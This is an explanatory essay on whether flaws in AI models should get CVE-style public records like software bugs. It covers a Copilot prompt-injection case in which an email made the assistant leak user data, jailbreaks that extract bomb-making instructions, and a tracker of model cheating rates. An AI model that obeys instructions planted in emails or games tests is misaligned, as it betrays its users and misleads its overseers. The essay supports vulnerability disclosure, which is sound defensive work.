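A software flaw gets a public record. For PHP's memory-limit bug, CVE-2026-109618, Daubois lists the people who reported it, the affected versions, and the four releases that repair it. Anyone who runs PHP can check their version number against these to see whether they have the fix.

Flaws in the software surrounding an AI model already receive CVE records, as the llama.cpp and vLLM bugs did. Some records also cover flaws that involve the model's behavior. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for its assistant 365 Copilot. An attacker could use prompt injection in an email to make the assistant leak a user's private data. The record has an owner, Microsoft, and a status, since the company repaired the service on its own servers. But it describes a leak from a product, and a company can stop such a leak without removing the model's tendency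 to follow instructions in emails.

Companies have mostly kept failures of the model itself out of this system. When Google opened a reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and asked people to report them through the product's feedback form. Other developers have paid for jailbreaks, but usually in separate programmes with their own rules.

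A shared system for reporting flaws in models would be useful. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that outside researchers who find a flaw often have nowhere suitable to report it, and that the same flaw may affect several companies' models. It proposes standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and a centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. An identifier for each flaw would also let customers ask a supplier about a specific failure.

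The objections are mainly about what counts as one flaw. Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz all reported PHP's memory-limit bug, and the PHP team could merge the reports because they all led to the same code. Two prompts that get bomb-making instructions out of a model may exploit one weakness or two, and there is no code that would show which. If every rewording got its own number, the list would be endless. Sorting reports is already a burden for ordinary software. The PHP Foundation says that between July and October 2026 its security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A model that misbehaves once in 500 attempts would lead to many reports that can't be reproduced.

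"Fixed" is the hardest part to apply to models. For PHP it means that the faulty jump is gone from the listed versions, and others can inspect the change and find out if the fix is incomplete. For a model it can mean only that a failure has become rarer on some set of prompts. Public measurements in 2026 have also been rates, such as the cheating rate that Gray Swan's tracker lists for each model. A useful record of a model's failure would therefore name the exact model version and the test, and give the failure rate before and after the repair. It would also have to be reopened for every new version, even if nobody had tried to change that behaviour.
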